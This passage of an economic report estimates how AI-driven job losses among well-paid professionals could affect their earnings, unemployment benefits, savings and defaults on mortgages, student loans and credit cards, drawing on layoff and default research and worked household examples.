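Unemployment benefit claims are more relevant to indebted professionals, because only people who held a job long enough to qualify and then lost it can make them. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) matched each California claimant's reported occupation to its AI exposure. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Those occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019.

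Graduates have fared worse. Monthly unemployment claims from people with a bachelor's degree in highly exposed jobs rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. In May 2026 they were still about 16,000, almost a quarter above the November 2022 level. In the San Francisco Bay Area, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% and remained high. AI can't explain all of the increase, because the 2023 peak coincided with tech companies undoing their pandemic hiring, and the average exposure of Bay Area claimants had started to climb months before ChatGPT's release. But it is harder to blame the pandemic for claims still being high three years later. More recently, claims have shown no sign of accelerating. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) put claims from highly exposed occupations at about 49,800 a month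 in October, slightly down and within the usual range.

These results seem to contradict the ADP data, in which departures from exposed jobs did not increase. The difference may be partly because many laid-off people find another job too quickly to claim unemployment benefits, so claims can rise without more layoffs if finding work takes longer. California also has an unusually large number of tech firms. Neither source suggests that large numbers of mid-career professionals were losing their jobs to AI by late 2026, but the Californian figures are some evidence that those who did lose jobs were having more trouble finding new ones than before.

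Research elsewhere is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no clear link between AI and overall employment. It also describes a study of freelance writers on an online platform, whose monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Freelancers have no notice period or salary, so AI is likely to affect their incomes before those of salaried employees.

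### How economists measure the cost of a layoff

Since few professionals have yet lost their jobs to AI, the best guide to what they would earn afterwards is research on earlier mass layoffs. The obvious measure, pay before minus pay after, is misleading because the worker's pay would have changed anyway. Economists therefore compare laid-off workers with similar people who kept their jobs:

earnings loss = (change in pay of comparable workers who stayed) − (change in pay of the laid-off worker)

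If the product manager earns $150,000 five years after her layoff, that is $30,000 less than her old salary. But if her former colleagues now earn $200,000, the layoff has cost her $50,000 a year. Researchers focus on mass layoffs, in which a firm cuts a large part of its staff at once, because a worker dismissed alone may have been the firm's weakest performer, whose pay would have lagged anyway.

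*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, established the method for measuring these losses. It used Pennsylvania earnings records for people who left an employer in the first half of the 1980s after at least six years there. Among those who left firms that were shrinking by 30% or more, pay began to slip about three years before they left, dropped sharply at the layoff and then recovered a little. In the fifth and sixth years after the layoff, it was still about 25% below what they could have expected. Losses were large even for people who found work at similar firms. The study probably understates the average loss because it leaves out anyone who earned nothing for a whole year. But Pennsylvania was losing its steel industry in the early 1980s and had an unusually weak job market, so losses elsewhere may be smaller.

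Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), used much broader data, national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. They added up twenty years of losses for men who had held their jobs at least three years, counting later years for less. A man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his old pay if national unemployment was below 6% when he was laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. In the first year, earnings were roughly a quarter lower after a layoff in good times and nearly 40% lower after one in a recession. Von Wachter, with Jae Song and Joyce Manchester, also found that workers laid off in the early 1980s recession still earned about 20% less after 15 to 20 years.

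Applied to a $180,000 salary, these losses look like this:

| When | Loss | On a $180,000 salary |
|---|---|---|
| First year, laid off in an expansion | about 25% | about $45,000 |
| First year, laid off in a recession | nearly 40% | about $70,000 |
| Fifth and sixth years (Pennsylvania, 1980s) | about 25% | about $45,000 a year |
| After 15 to 20 years (early 1980s recession) | about 20% | about $36,000 a year |
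| Twenty-year total, unemployment below 6% | 1.4 years' pay | $252,000 |
| Twenty-year total, unemployment above 8% | 2.8 years' pay | $504,000 |

With unemployment at 4%, a layoff in late 2026 is among the milder cases of pay loss, but it would be among the severe ones at the 10.2% unemployment in Citrini's memo.

Even the severe cases are far milder than Citrini's example, in which the product manager loses 75% of her pay. After a 40% cut she would earn $108,000, and her mortgage would take 42% of it. After a 25% cut it would take about 34%. Both are uncomfortable, but many households would keep paying. The mortgage would take her whole salary only if displacement by AI caused a pay loss about three times the average lasting loss in Pennsylvania.

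The method also compares a displaced worker's pay with what her former colleagues now earn. A fixed mortgage payment doesn't rise with wages, so the relevant comparison for a borrower is with her old salary. If her former colleagues' pay rises by 3% a year, about the current national rate, they earn $208,700 after five years. A 25% shortfall leaves her with $156,500, which is only 13% below her old salary, and the mortgage takes 29% of her pay. But if AI pushed down pay for the whole occupation, the colleagues who stayed would earn less too, and the measured loss could look small while she struggled to pay the mortgage.

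### Graduates and people who change occupation

The averages cover everyone from machinists to managers. Henry Farber, in *What Do We Know about Job Loss in the United States?* (2005), found that better-educated people who lost a job were more likely to be working again, and to be working full-time. But those who found new jobs took significant pay cuts, whatever their education.

In Sweden, Susan Athey and colleagues used machine learning on administrative records to predict which workers lost the most earnings when their workplace closed. The worst-hit tenth lost half their annual earnings in the following year, and two and a half years' worth of earnings over a decade. The least affected tenth lost under 6% in the first year. Older people with less schooling made up much of the worst-hit group, and their losses were often large because they found no new job. This evidence suggests that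 a typical graduate would lose less than the averages above, although a 55-year-old accountant might not.

Displaced professionals' later pay depends heavily on whether they can stay in their line of work. Christopher Huckfeldt found in *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* (2022) that the cost of job loss was concentrated among workers who had to take jobs in lower-skilled occupations, and that this happened more often in recessions. An engineer who moves to a rival firm soon recovers most of her income, unlike one who ends up working in a warehouse.

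That finding makes the historical averages a doubtful guide to AI. In most past layoffs, an employer failed while the occupation survived elsewhere. Displacement by AI would reduce demand for the same work at every employer, so more people would have to leave the field. *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) comes closest to measuring this. It uses the skills employers asked for in online job ads to estimate how fast each occupation was changing, and attributes 45% of the earnings decline after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the skills their old occupation had come to require moved to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills were still useful.

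Graduates may avoid some of these pay losses, because they tend to learn new tools faster and their skills transfer to more jobs. But Braxton and Taska's work covers changes that affected occupations one at a time. If AI reached law, accounting and software within the same few years, the related occupations where displaced graduates usually find work would be shrinking too. Past data don't cover that case, so historical losses are better treated as a lower bound.

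### What replaces the pay

Severance is usually the first money a laid-off worker receives. American federal law does not require employers to pay any, though large ones must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Many companies offer one or two weeks' pay for each year of service. After five years, two weeks a year would give the product manager about $34,600. Big technology firms have been more generous. When Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, it offered 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every year worked, which in her case would come to $90,000. A small software company that is losing customers to AI might pay nothing.

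Unemployment insurance replaces far less of a professional salary than most people would guess. States usually set the benefit at around half of previous pay, up to a weekly maximum that a high earner reaches long before half. In California, according to Hyman and colleagues, that maximum is $450 a week for up to 26 weeks. Florida is meaner, with $275 a week, and for only 12 weeks when the state's unemployment is low. Washington, where Seattle's tech workers live, is among the most generous states, and its maximum was $1,152 a week for claims opened in the year to June 2026. The product manager earned $3,462 a week, so her benefits would compare as follows:

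| State | Weekly maximum | Weeks | Share of weekly pay replaced | Total | Share of a year's salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $275 | 12 | 8% | $3,300 | 1.8% |
| California | $450 | 26 | 13% | $11,700 | 6.5% |
| Washington | $1,152 | 26 | 33% | $29,952 | 16.6% |

Before federal income tax, a month of unemployment benefits comes to about $1,190 in Florida, $1,950 in California and $4,990 in Washington. Only the Washington benefits would cover a mortgage payment of $3,790. Professionals still claim benefits. Hyman and colleagues studied six mass layoffs that employers had publicly attributed to AI and estimated that about 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

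If she lived in California, received ten weeks' severance, spent six months without work and then drove for six months at a rate of $45,000 a year, her first-year income would be about $34,600 in severance, $11,700 in unemployment benefits and $22,500 in earnings. The total, $68,800, is 38% of her old salary, and the mortgage would take about two-thirds of it. In the second year she would have only her driving income, and how long she could keep paying the mortgage would depend on her savings. She could not collect benefits while driving, because California disregards only about a quarter of a claimant's weekly earnings, and earning $865 a week would reduce her benefit to zero.

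Health insurance widens the gap. KFF, a health research organisation, found that employer family cover cost an average of $26,993 in 2025, of which workers paid $6,850. A laid-off worker can usually keep the plan for 18 months by paying the entire premium plus a 2% fee, or about $2,290 a month. That is more than the Californian benefit, although a subsidised plan bought elsewhere might cost less.

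Governments can raise unemployment benefits in a crisis. In 2020 Congress added $600 a week to every claim for about four months, which would have raised California's maximum benefit to $1,050 a week, or 30% of the product manager's salary. After the 2008 crisis it extended payments to as long as 99 weeks in the worst-hit states. Congress took both measures during deep national recessions. It might not do the same for a slump confined to a few well-paid occupations, with national unemployment near 4%.

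Unemployment benefits vary widely in other countries. France pays most former high earners 57% of their gross salary, but cuts this by up to 30% after six months for those under 55. Canada pays 55%, up to C$729 a week in 2026, which is about a fifth of a C$180,000 salary. Britain pays a flat contributory benefit of under £100 a week for six months. A displaced manager with a large mortgage would therefore face much less immediate pressure in Paris than in London or Toronto.

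For many couples the most valuable protection is a second salary. If the product manager's husband earns $90,000, their joint income falls from $270,000 to $135,000 when she starts driving. The mortgage then takes 34% of their income, whereas it would take all of hers alone. A spouse who was not working, or was working part-time, can also work more. Melvin Stephens, in *Worker Displacement and the Added Worker Effect* (2002), found that the wives of displaced men worked more for years afterwards and made up roughly a quarter of the lost income. Couples who already both work full-time have little room to do that, and a loan approved on two salaries depends on both continuing. If the husband is also in software in San Jose, both could lose their jobs to the same shock, and each would then receive at most $450 a week in unemployment benefits.

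## Why mortgage borrowers stop paying

A displaced professional can keep paying her mortgage long after her income stops covering it, by using savings, a partner's wages or credit cards. Economists have disagreed since the 1980s about what makes owners stop paying. If losing income is enough, layoffs caused by AI would lead to missed payments on their own. If owners default only when the home is also worth less than the loan, stable house prices would protect lenders even from heavy job losses.

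### Three theories of default

An owner who owes more than her home is worth has negative equity, or is "underwater". In a strategic default, an owner who can afford the payments stops making them because she is underwater. Suppose the product manager kept her job and still owed $600,000, but the value of her home fell from $750,000 to $450,000. She could stop paying, let the lender take the house and rent a similar one.

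In a cash-flow default, an event such as job loss, illness or divorce leaves the owner unable to pay, and she would have stopped paying even if she had equity in the home. A double-trigger default happens only when the owner both loses her income and owes more than the house is worth, so she can't sell it to clear the loan.

Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, define the theories by what the same borrower would do in different circumstances:

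| Theory | Only a loss of income or similar event | Only negative equity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Pays | Defaults | Defaults |
| Cash-flow | Defaults | Pays | Defaults |
| Double-trigger | Pays | Pays | Defaults |

The question has been hard to settle because nobody can observe all three columns for one person. For years most researchers dismissed cash-flow default, reasoning that an owner with equity who couldn't pay would sell, repay the loan and keep the difference. That view is reassuring for lenders to professionals, because most of these borrowers have plenty of equity.

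### Most underwater owners keep paying

House prices in Massachusetts fell by 22.7% between the summer of 1988 and the winter of 1993. *Negative Equity and Foreclosure* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2008) used the state's property deeds, which recorded the price and mortgage for every home bought since January 1987, and local price indexes to estimate how many borrowers owed more than their homes were worth. About 100,300 borrowers were probably in that position at the end of 1991. Over the next three years, 6.4% of them lost their homes to foreclosure.

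The count is rough, because the deeds did not show how much of each loan the owner had repaid or whether she had borrowed more. It also leaves out people who fell behind and caught up. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that owners walk away as soon as they owe more than the house is worth. Foote and colleagues argued that staying is usually the sensible choice for someone with a steady income, since she needs somewhere to live and the price may recover. In their view, a foreclosure requires both negative equity and a cash problem. They gave the 2001 recession as an example of cash problems without negative equity, and it produced no wave of foreclosures. That recession was mild, however, so it is weak evidence about the effects of a deep loss of professional income.

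### Job loss and default in household surveys

Mortgage records do not show whether a borrower still has a job. The Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, tracks employment, and in 2009 it began asking whether people were behind on their mortgages. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2015) used the answers to compare borrowers by employment. In the first version of the study, which covered 5,281 households from the 2009 and 2011 surveys, 10.1% of households whose head had been unemployed in the past year were at least two payments behind, compared with 3.0% of the rest.

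After adjusting for differences between employed and unemployed borrowers, such as education, loan terms and location, Gerardi and colleagues found that job loss raised the chance of default by about five percentage points. In the published version, which added the 2013 survey, they found that a job loss had about the same effect as a 35% fall in equity.

Nine in ten of the unemployed borrowers were not in default, though. If a tenth of a group of borrowers lost their jobs and the survey's rates applied, the share in default would rise only from 3.0% to about 3.7%. The loan example at the start of the report assumed a 10% chance of default in the year after displacement. That is close to the survey's figure for the unemployed, although the survey counts people who are behind on the day of the interview.

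Gerardi and colleagues then asked who could afford to pay. A household "can pay" if its income after the mortgage covers everything it spent in the previous year. It "can't pay" if what remains is below the subsistence level that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses when it assesses borrowers. Many households fall in between. The default rates for the two extreme groups were:

| | Loan under 90% of home value | Loan over 90% of home value |
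|---|---|---|
| Can pay | 0.7% | about 4% |
| Can't pay | 7.5% | nearly 20% |

Ability to pay matters whether or not the owner has equity. Among households whose loan is under 90% of the home's value, those that can't pay are more than ten times as likely to default as those that can. Yet even in the worst group, about four in five were still paying. Gerardi and colleagues could not trace where the money came from, but suspected savings, borrowing and help from relatives. Households like these would look sound in a lender's records.

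### Why strategic default once looked common

Earlier studies attributed between 30% and 70% of defaults in the 2008 crisis to strategic choice. They typically lacked data on individual incomes and used the local unemployment rate instead, which doesn't show whether a particular borrower has lost a job. This can make the link between income and default look weak and lead researchers to blame negative equity for defaults that job loss caused. In the first version of the Gerardi study, a household's own job loss roughly tripled its default rate, but the unemployment rate in its state was not correlated with default.

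Data on individual households reduce the problem but don't remove it. Gerardi and colleagues classed 38% of the defaults in their later sample as strategic because, by the test in the table above, those borrowers could have paid. But the survey records income and spending for the previous calendar year. Gerardi and colleagues subtracted the earnings of anyone who was out of work at the interview, but did not adjust for changes among people who still had jobs. Someone whose pay was cut in February, or who faced a large medical bill that month, might therefore appear able to pay.

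Ganong and Noel checked the test on borrowers with no strategic reason to default. An owner with equity gains nothing by handing her home to the lender, so her default must have some other cause. In the same household survey, 39% of underwater defaulters and 37% of defaulters with equity passed the "can pay" test. In bank records, the figures were 33.3% and 33.6%. The test wrongly labelled about a third of defaulters as able to pay, whether or not they were underwater.

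For their own estimate, Ganong and Noel linked mortgages that JPMorgan Chase serviced to the same customers' checking accounts. This gave them 86,693 defaults by owners with equity and 52,519 by underwater owners between 2008 and 2015, with default defined as three missed payments. They measured how far each customer's monthly income had fallen over the year before default, as a share of the mortgage payment. The average falls were:

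- 92.8% for defaulters with equity
- 87.1% for underwater defaulters
- 0.9% for all underwater borrowers, whether or not they defaulted

If every underwater default were strategic, the underwater defaulters' incomes would have changed no more than those of other underwater owners. If every one involved a loss of income or another such event, their incomes would have fallen as far as those of defaulters with equity. The share that needed such an event is how far the actual figure lies between those two extremes:

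share = (87.1 − 0.9) / (92.8 − 0.9) = 86.2 / 91.9 ≈ 94%

That leaves 6% for strategic default. The bank data are also noisy. About a third of the defaulters with equity appeared to have gained income, perhaps because severance pay or retirement account withdrawals looked like earnings. But the same noise affects both groups of defaulters, so it largely cancels out when Ganong and Noel compare their averages.

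To separate cash-flow from double-trigger defaults, they also had to estimate how many underwater borrowers defaulted because they were underwater. Comparing owners with and without equity would mislead, since a local slump can both destroy jobs and lower house prices. Instead, they used the fact that prices swing more in some cities than in others when the wider region booms or slumps, and controlled for local industries and employment. Negative equity raised the default rate by 43%, so 30% (1 − 1/1.43) of underwater defaults would not have happened without it. The other 70% were cash-flow defaults. The 30% includes both strategic and double-trigger defaults, and since 6% were strategic, 24% were double-trigger.

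The 6% estimate for strategic default is firmer than the 70% estimate for the cash-flow share. The 6% barely changed from year to year, and it was similar in states where lenders can't pursue borrowers for the shortfall. Strategic default became noticeable only when the loan was more than twice the value of the home, which applied to 0.5% of defaulters. The 70% depends on how well the regional comparison isolates the effect of house prices. Ganong and Noel got a cash-flow share of 50% when they used another study's estimate for borrowers with adjustable loans that let them choose how much to pay each month.

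*What Triggers Mortgage Default?* (Low, 2022) supports the same conclusion with a survey designed for the question. It matched borrowers' own accounts of why they fell behind to a database of 5% of American mortgages. Nearly all the defaulters reported at least one event that had strained their finances. For about a third of them, it was something other than a loss of income, such as a divorce or a medical bill, which income data would miss. People may be reluctant to admit that they chose not to pay, so the survey alone would not be conclusive. It is more persuasive because it agrees with bank records, which do not depend on what borrowers say.

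It is still unclear why so few borrowers walk away from their mortgages. In a 2018 review, Foote and Willen called it an unsolved question why underwater and distressed households rarely default. Ganong and Noel could match their data with a standard economic model only by assuming that defaulting feels as bad as permanently losing a quarter of one's consumption. In *Is There a Puzzle in Underwater Mortgage Default?* (2025), Loewenstein, Willen and colleagues modeled rents realistically and needed a much smaller penalty for defaulting to eliminate strategic default. Both explanations imply that professionals who keep their salaries will keep paying, even if AI has lowered the value of their homes.

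### Owners with high pay and large equity

The typical defaulter in these studies was not a well-paid professional, so the results for high earners rest on a small part of the evidence. In the Chase data, six months before default, underwater defaulters had an average of about $4,500 a month coming into their accounts and a balance of under $1,800. Defaulters in the later Gerardi sample had a median household income of $60,000, although a tenth of them had at least $130,000.

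Large equity makes default rarer but does not prevent it. In 2011, when American house prices were at their lowest, 8.7% of underwater borrowers in the Chase data were in default, compared with 1.2% of those whose loans were no more than 80% of the home's value. Yet 62% of the defaults that Ganong and Noel studied were by owners who still had equity. Many of these owners presumably caught up or sold later, since default here means three missed payments, not foreclosure. But Low found that only 52% of owners who lost their homes to foreclosure were underwater, even counting those whose equity was too small to cover the costs of a sale. Adding everyone who reported a disaster affecting a property raised the figure to only 57%.

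Owners with equity lose their homes partly because houses are slow to sell and banks are reluctant to lend against them to people without a salary. A professional in an ordinary market has a better chance than most of selling in time. If a normal sale costs 7% of the price, the product manager, who owes $600,000 on a $750,000 home, could still repay her loan by selling after its value fell by up to 14%. Her neighbour with the 3% mortgage, who owes $533,000 on a $900,000 home, could do so after a fall of up to 36%. Falling prices could therefore prevent her and other recent buyers in the same position from repaying their loans by selling, but would hardly ever prevent him from doing so.

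She would also need to realise early that she has to sell. MBA Newslink's *MBA Chart of the Week*, which sorts defaults by cause, separates lasting losses of income from temporary ones. After an ordinary layoff, it makes sense to pay the mortgage from savings and wait for a similar job. If AI has permanently reduced demand for her work, doing so uses up the cash she would need while the house is on the market. None of the studies of the 2008 crisis measured how quickly professionals revise their expectations, which may matter as much as their equity.

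The closest precedent for mass job loss when owners have high home equity is the pandemic recession of 2020. Few owners were underwater and foreclosures stayed low, but it is hard to tell how much equity helped, because the government was also sending out money and lenders were letting borrowers pause payments. Low thinks foreclosure rates in 2020 and 2021 could have been much higher without these measures. Well-paid owners with equity probably default because they run out of cash, as other borrowers do, but more of them will avoid foreclosure by selling.

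### How much cash high earners have

Cash in the bank predicts mortgage default better than home equity does. JPMorgan Chase Institute's *Trading Equity for Liquidity* (2019), by Diana Farrell, Kanav Bhagat and Chen Zhao, grouped borrowers by how many months of mortgage payments they held in checking and savings accounts just after buying a home. Of those with less than one month's payment, 1.8% defaulted within three years, compared with 0.3% of those with three to four months' worth. The group with the least cash made up 20% of borrowers and 54% of defaults. Savings beyond four months' worth made little difference.

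JPMorgan Chase researchers compared the roles of savings and home equity, using accounts and loans in January 2013 and defaults in 2014. Among borrowers who owed 91% of the home's value and had less than one month's payment saved, 4.2% defaulted. Among those who owed 93% but had three to four months' payments saved, 1.3% did. Savings do not explain the whole difference. People who save may also be more careful in other ways, and the bank could see only accounts held at Chase. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. The researchers also found that default closely followed a large drop in income, whether or not the borrower was underwater and whatever share of income the mortgage took.

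High earners are more likely than most adults to have an emergency fund, but not all of them do. The Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, part of its household survey for 2025, reports that 55% of adults said they had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. The share was 75% among those with family incomes of $100,000 or more and 21% among those with less than $25,000, according to *Emergency Fund Statistics 2026*, which reproduces the survey's figures. A quarter of the higher-income group lacked a three-month fund, although some could sell investments or borrow instead.

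Three months of saved payments may not be enough for displaced professionals. The product manager in the Citrini memo searches for half a year before giving up on her old line of work. The low default rates among borrowers with four or more months' payments saved may also be misleading, because they come from years when most of those borrowers kept their jobs.

### Pay and savings in company shares

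Some professionals hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares. Large technology companies commonly pay senior staff partly in restricted stock, which they promise at hiring and hand over in instalments, often over four years. An employee who is laid off usually loses the remaining instalments. If the share price has also fallen, the shares she already has are worth less just when she needs to sell them.

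The autumn of 2026 showed how fast that can happen. *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro 2026, *Newsweek*) reported that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 18% between 6 October and 20 November. Meta and Alphabet each lost about a quarter of their value, and Nvidia lost 47.5%. An Nvidia employee with $100,000 in shares at the start would have had $52,500 left. When chief executive Jensen Huang returned after a brief resignation, Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% in a day and then fell 5.9%, so the employee's holding would have recovered to about $65,000.

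Carbonaro linked the sell-off to worries about AI valuations and the turmoil around Huang. The sell-off shows that an engineer's savings can shrink by a quarter in six weeks. An industry slump could bring layoffs at the same time. The sell-off is not evidence that AI was displacing the companies' staff.

AI could displace workers without lowering their employer's share price. A company that replaces half its engineers with AI and keeps its customers should become more profitable, so the engineers it lets go could leave with valuable stock. Staff at a software company whose customers switch to AI would be worse off, since they could lose their jobs while their shares fell.

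### One household after a layoff

Suppose a product manager who earned $180,000 a year loses her job, and her household's necessary expenses are $10,400 a month. The mortgage takes $3,790, property tax and home insurance $910, and health insurance $2,290, which is the full price of staying on her old employer's plan. Another $710 goes to a student loan and minimum card payments, and $2,700 to food, utilities and the car. The household has $40,000 in savings, enough to cover the mortgage, property tax and home insurance for more than eight months, but all of its expenses for less than four.

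She receives three months' severance, which after tax roughly matches her old take-home pay for those months. During that time the household spends as it did before and saves nothing. She then collects unemployment benefits of $2,000 a month, close to the California maximum, for six months. In one version she has a partner who brings home $4,500 a month, and in the other she has no partner.

With the partner, the household is short $3,900 a month while the benefits last and $5,900 a month afterwards. Alone, she is short $8,400 a month from the start of month four.

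| End of month | Savings with a partner | Savings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $28,300 | $14,800 |
| 8 | $20,500 | None |
| 9 | $16,600 | None |
| 11 | $4,800 | None |
| 12 | None | None |

The money lasts about 12 months from the layoff if she has a partner and about 8 if she doesn't, in which case it runs out before her benefits end. If the couple limited their spending to the $10,400 from the first day and saved the partner's pay during the severance months, they would add $13,500 to their savings and last about 14 months. If the $40,000 had been in Meta stock and had fallen by 24%, as the stock did that autumn, the money would last about six and a half months for her alone and about ten for the couple.

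Now suppose she finds a job that pays 60% of her old salary, or $108,000. That is much better than the driving job in Citrini's memo, and the 40% pay cut is close to the first-year loss that economists have measured for workers laid off in recessions. Her take-home pay would be roughly $6,800 a month, depending on the state. The partner's $4,500 brings the household's income to $11,300, enough to cover its $10,400 of outgoings. Without a partner's income, she would be $3,600 short each month.

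If she had a job with subsidised health cover and paid the average worker's share of a family plan, her outgoings would fall to about $8,700, but she would still be about $1,900 short. Skipping the student loan and card payments would save only $710. She can't keep the house on that salary unless she finds more income or a lender agrees to lower the payment.

If house prices haven't fallen, she can sell for $750,000, pay the 7% in selling costs, repay the $600,000 mortgage and keep about $97,500. Whether she can do that without missing a payment depends on when she starts a new job. If she starts six months after the layoff, her remaining $14,800 covers the $1,900 monthly shortfall for nearly eight months, which should be enough time to find a buyer. If she starts after month eight, she has no money left to cover the shortfall and begins to fall behind almost at once, even though she still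 has 20% equity in her home.

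## Student loans, credit cards and other consumer debt

Missing a payment on one consumer loan rarely breaks the terms of a household's other loans, though it often does so for a company, according to Liberty Street Economics' *When the Household Pie Shrinks, Who Gets Their Slice?* (2025). A family that can't pay every bill can therefore stop paying one credit card and remain in good standing with its mortgage lender. The order in which households stop paying their debts determines which lenders see missed payments first after a layoff.

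### Which bills go unpaid first

In a Philadelphia Fed study, *Which Debt Payments Do Borrowers Prioritize?*, Lee (2026) used five rounds of a national survey, from July 2025 to July 2026, that asked people which debts they would pay in full in a month when they could not cover everything. Lee kept the 14,660 people who had at least two kinds of debt and compared each person's answers with one another, because mortgage holders may be more reliable payers than student loan holders. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the chance of paying the housing bill in full and the chance of paying each other debt in full.

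| Debt | Everyone | Income under $40,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan | 8.1 | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Credit card | 30.7 | 35.2 | 23.1 |
| Student loan | 48.9 | 55.2 | 35.4 |

High earners rank their debts in the same order as everyone else, with smaller gaps between them. These rankings come from answers to a hypothetical question, and people might behave differently if they were actually short of cash. Student loans may also rank lower than they once did, because federal borrowers had recently gone more than three years without having to pay.

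Credit records show which debts people actually paid. Liberty Street Economics' *Who Pays What First?* (2021) describes the usual method as a "head-to-head conflict", in which researchers take people who have two kinds of loan and are behind on only one, then count how often it is each kind. These studies generally agree with the survey that people pay loans secured by a house or car before credit cards, but they disagree about where car loans rank. The credit-scoring company FICO found in *Consumers prioritize auto over mortgage payments* that borrowers were again paying the car loan before the mortgage, as they had before the pandemic. That is a reasonable choice for someone who needs to drive to work, since a lender can repossess a car within weeks, while a foreclosure takes many months.

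The order in which borrowers pay their debts can also change. In the years after the 2008 crash, the credit bureau TransUnion compared borrowers who had a car loan, a card and a mortgage. It found 39.1% behind on the mortgage alone, 17.3% behind on a card alone and 9.5% behind on the car alone, according to Banking Exchange's *Putting car loans ahead of cards and mortgages*. TransUnion's Ezra Becker explained in American Banker's *Return to Normal as Consumers Pay Mortgages Before Credit Cards* that many owners were underwater and needed their cards to make ends meet. The change was especially large among borrowers with high credit scores. FICO's *Consumers Prioritize Mortgage Payments Over Auto* attributed some of this to strategic default. The bank-account evidence, in which only about 6% of underwater defaults were strategic, suggests that strategic default played a small part.

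The order in which professionals in 2026 would stop paying their debts probably depends on when they bought their homes. Owners with large equity have a strong reason to keep paying the mortgage and fall behind on other debts first. A recent buyer in a city where home prices are falling might stop paying the mortgage and keep paying the credit cards, as underwater owners did after 2008.

But skipping the smaller debts would save the laid-off product manager only $710 a month. Borrowing would help her far more. Mortgage companies generally don't accept credit cards, but she could charge her food, utilities, car costs and health insurance. With $30,000 of unused card limit, her money would last about ten and a half months without a partner's income, compared with about eight. At the end she would owe another $30,000 at about 21%, which adds $535 a month in interest. Until then every lender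 would report her as current, and the only sign of trouble would be a card balance rising by about $5,000 a month.

### Student loans after a layoff

Households with a graduate degree owed more than half of all education debt in 2019, and most of it is owed to the federal government. Unlike mortgage and credit card borrowers, federal student loan borrowers can ask for a payment tied to their income. A displaced lawyer can therefore have her federal loan payment reduced regardless of her credit score and without relying on the lender's goodwill.

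The rules for income-driven repayment of federal student loans changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026. The most generous plan, SAVE, began in 2023 and charged graduate borrowers up to 10% of their income above 225% of the poverty line. Republican-led states challenged it, and courts had blocked it by summer 2024. The tax and spending law that Congress passed in July 2025 created a replacement, the Repayment Assistance Plan (RAP), which opened in July 2026. Borrowers on RAP pay a percentage of their whole adjusted gross income, rising from 1% just above $10,000 to 10% above $100,000, with a minimum of $10 a month and a discount of $50 a month for each dependant. RAP forgives any remaining balance after 30 years, compared with 20 or 25 under the older plans.

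Suppose a single lawyer earns $180,000 and owes $100,000 in federal loans at 7%. On the traditional ten-year schedule she pays $1,161 a month. Her RAP payment would be:

| Income | Rate | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| $180,000 | 10% | $1,500 |
| $108,000 | 10% | $900 |
| $45,000 | 4% | $150 |
| None | Minimum | $10 |

While she has her old job, the fixed schedule is cheaper than RAP, so she has no reason to switch until she loses it. At $45,000 a year, she would pay $150 a month under RAP, about twice what SAVE would have charged but a small fraction of the $1,161 due on the fixed schedule. Her loan accrues $583 a month in interest, and RAP cancels the $433 that her payment doesn't cover, so her debt would not grow. RAP would hardly help in the milder case, a 40% pay cut to $108,000, because she would still owe $900 a month.

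A displaced professional has to apply for RAP. If she simply stops paying, she goes into default after about 270 days. The plan normally uses the last tax return, which would show her old salary, so she also has to send in proof of her current income. If she is married, RAP counts her spouse's pay too unless they file taxes separately. If she earned $45,000 and her spouse earned $90,000, her payment on a joint return would be $1,125 a month.

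Defaulting on a federal student loan used to cost borrowers money immediately, because the government can take tax refunds and up to 15% of take-home pay without going to court. It restarted collections in May 2025 after a five-year break, then suspended them again in January 2026 before garnishing wages on any scale. In May 2026 there was no timetable for resuming, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Federal Student Loan Defaults Return After Pandemic Pause* (2026). For now the main penalty is a damaged credit record. Recent defaulters' credit scores fell by 91 points on average, and a borrower starting at 780 would probably lose more, at a time when they might need to refinance.

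### Private loans

Private student loans have no income-based plan. A lender may choose to allow some months of reduced payments. Many lenders treat a loan as in default after about 120 days of missed payments. A parent who co-signed owes the money too.

Some professionals refinanced their federal student loans with a private lender to get a lower rate. Lenders offered the best rates to people with high, steady salaries, so the borrowers who gave up federal protection tend to be those who would be most surprised to be displaced by AI.

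The second group is newer. Until July 2026, graduate students could borrow up to the full cost of their course through the federal Grad PLUS programme. The 2025 law closed it to new borrowers and capped federal loans at $20,500 a year and $100,000 in total for most graduate degrees, including business and computing, and at $50,000 a year and $200,000 in total for professional degrees such as law and medicine. Philadelphia Fed researchers expected the caps to leave nearly one borrower in three with a funding gap. Private lenders have begun to fill it. Graduate lending doubled in the third quarter, at average rates of 8.75%, according to Farrington (2026), in *Sallie Mae And Navient Miss Earnings As Graduate Student Loan Volume Doubles*.

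If the lawyer had borrowed her $100,000 privately at that rate over ten years, she would owe $1,253 a month. After her pay fell to $45,000, the payments would take a third of her gross income, compared with 4% under RAP. Most of this new debt belongs to people still in graduate school, so it will matter more for a shock in 2029 than for one in 2027.

### Why student loan delinquency is rising while fewer people fall behind

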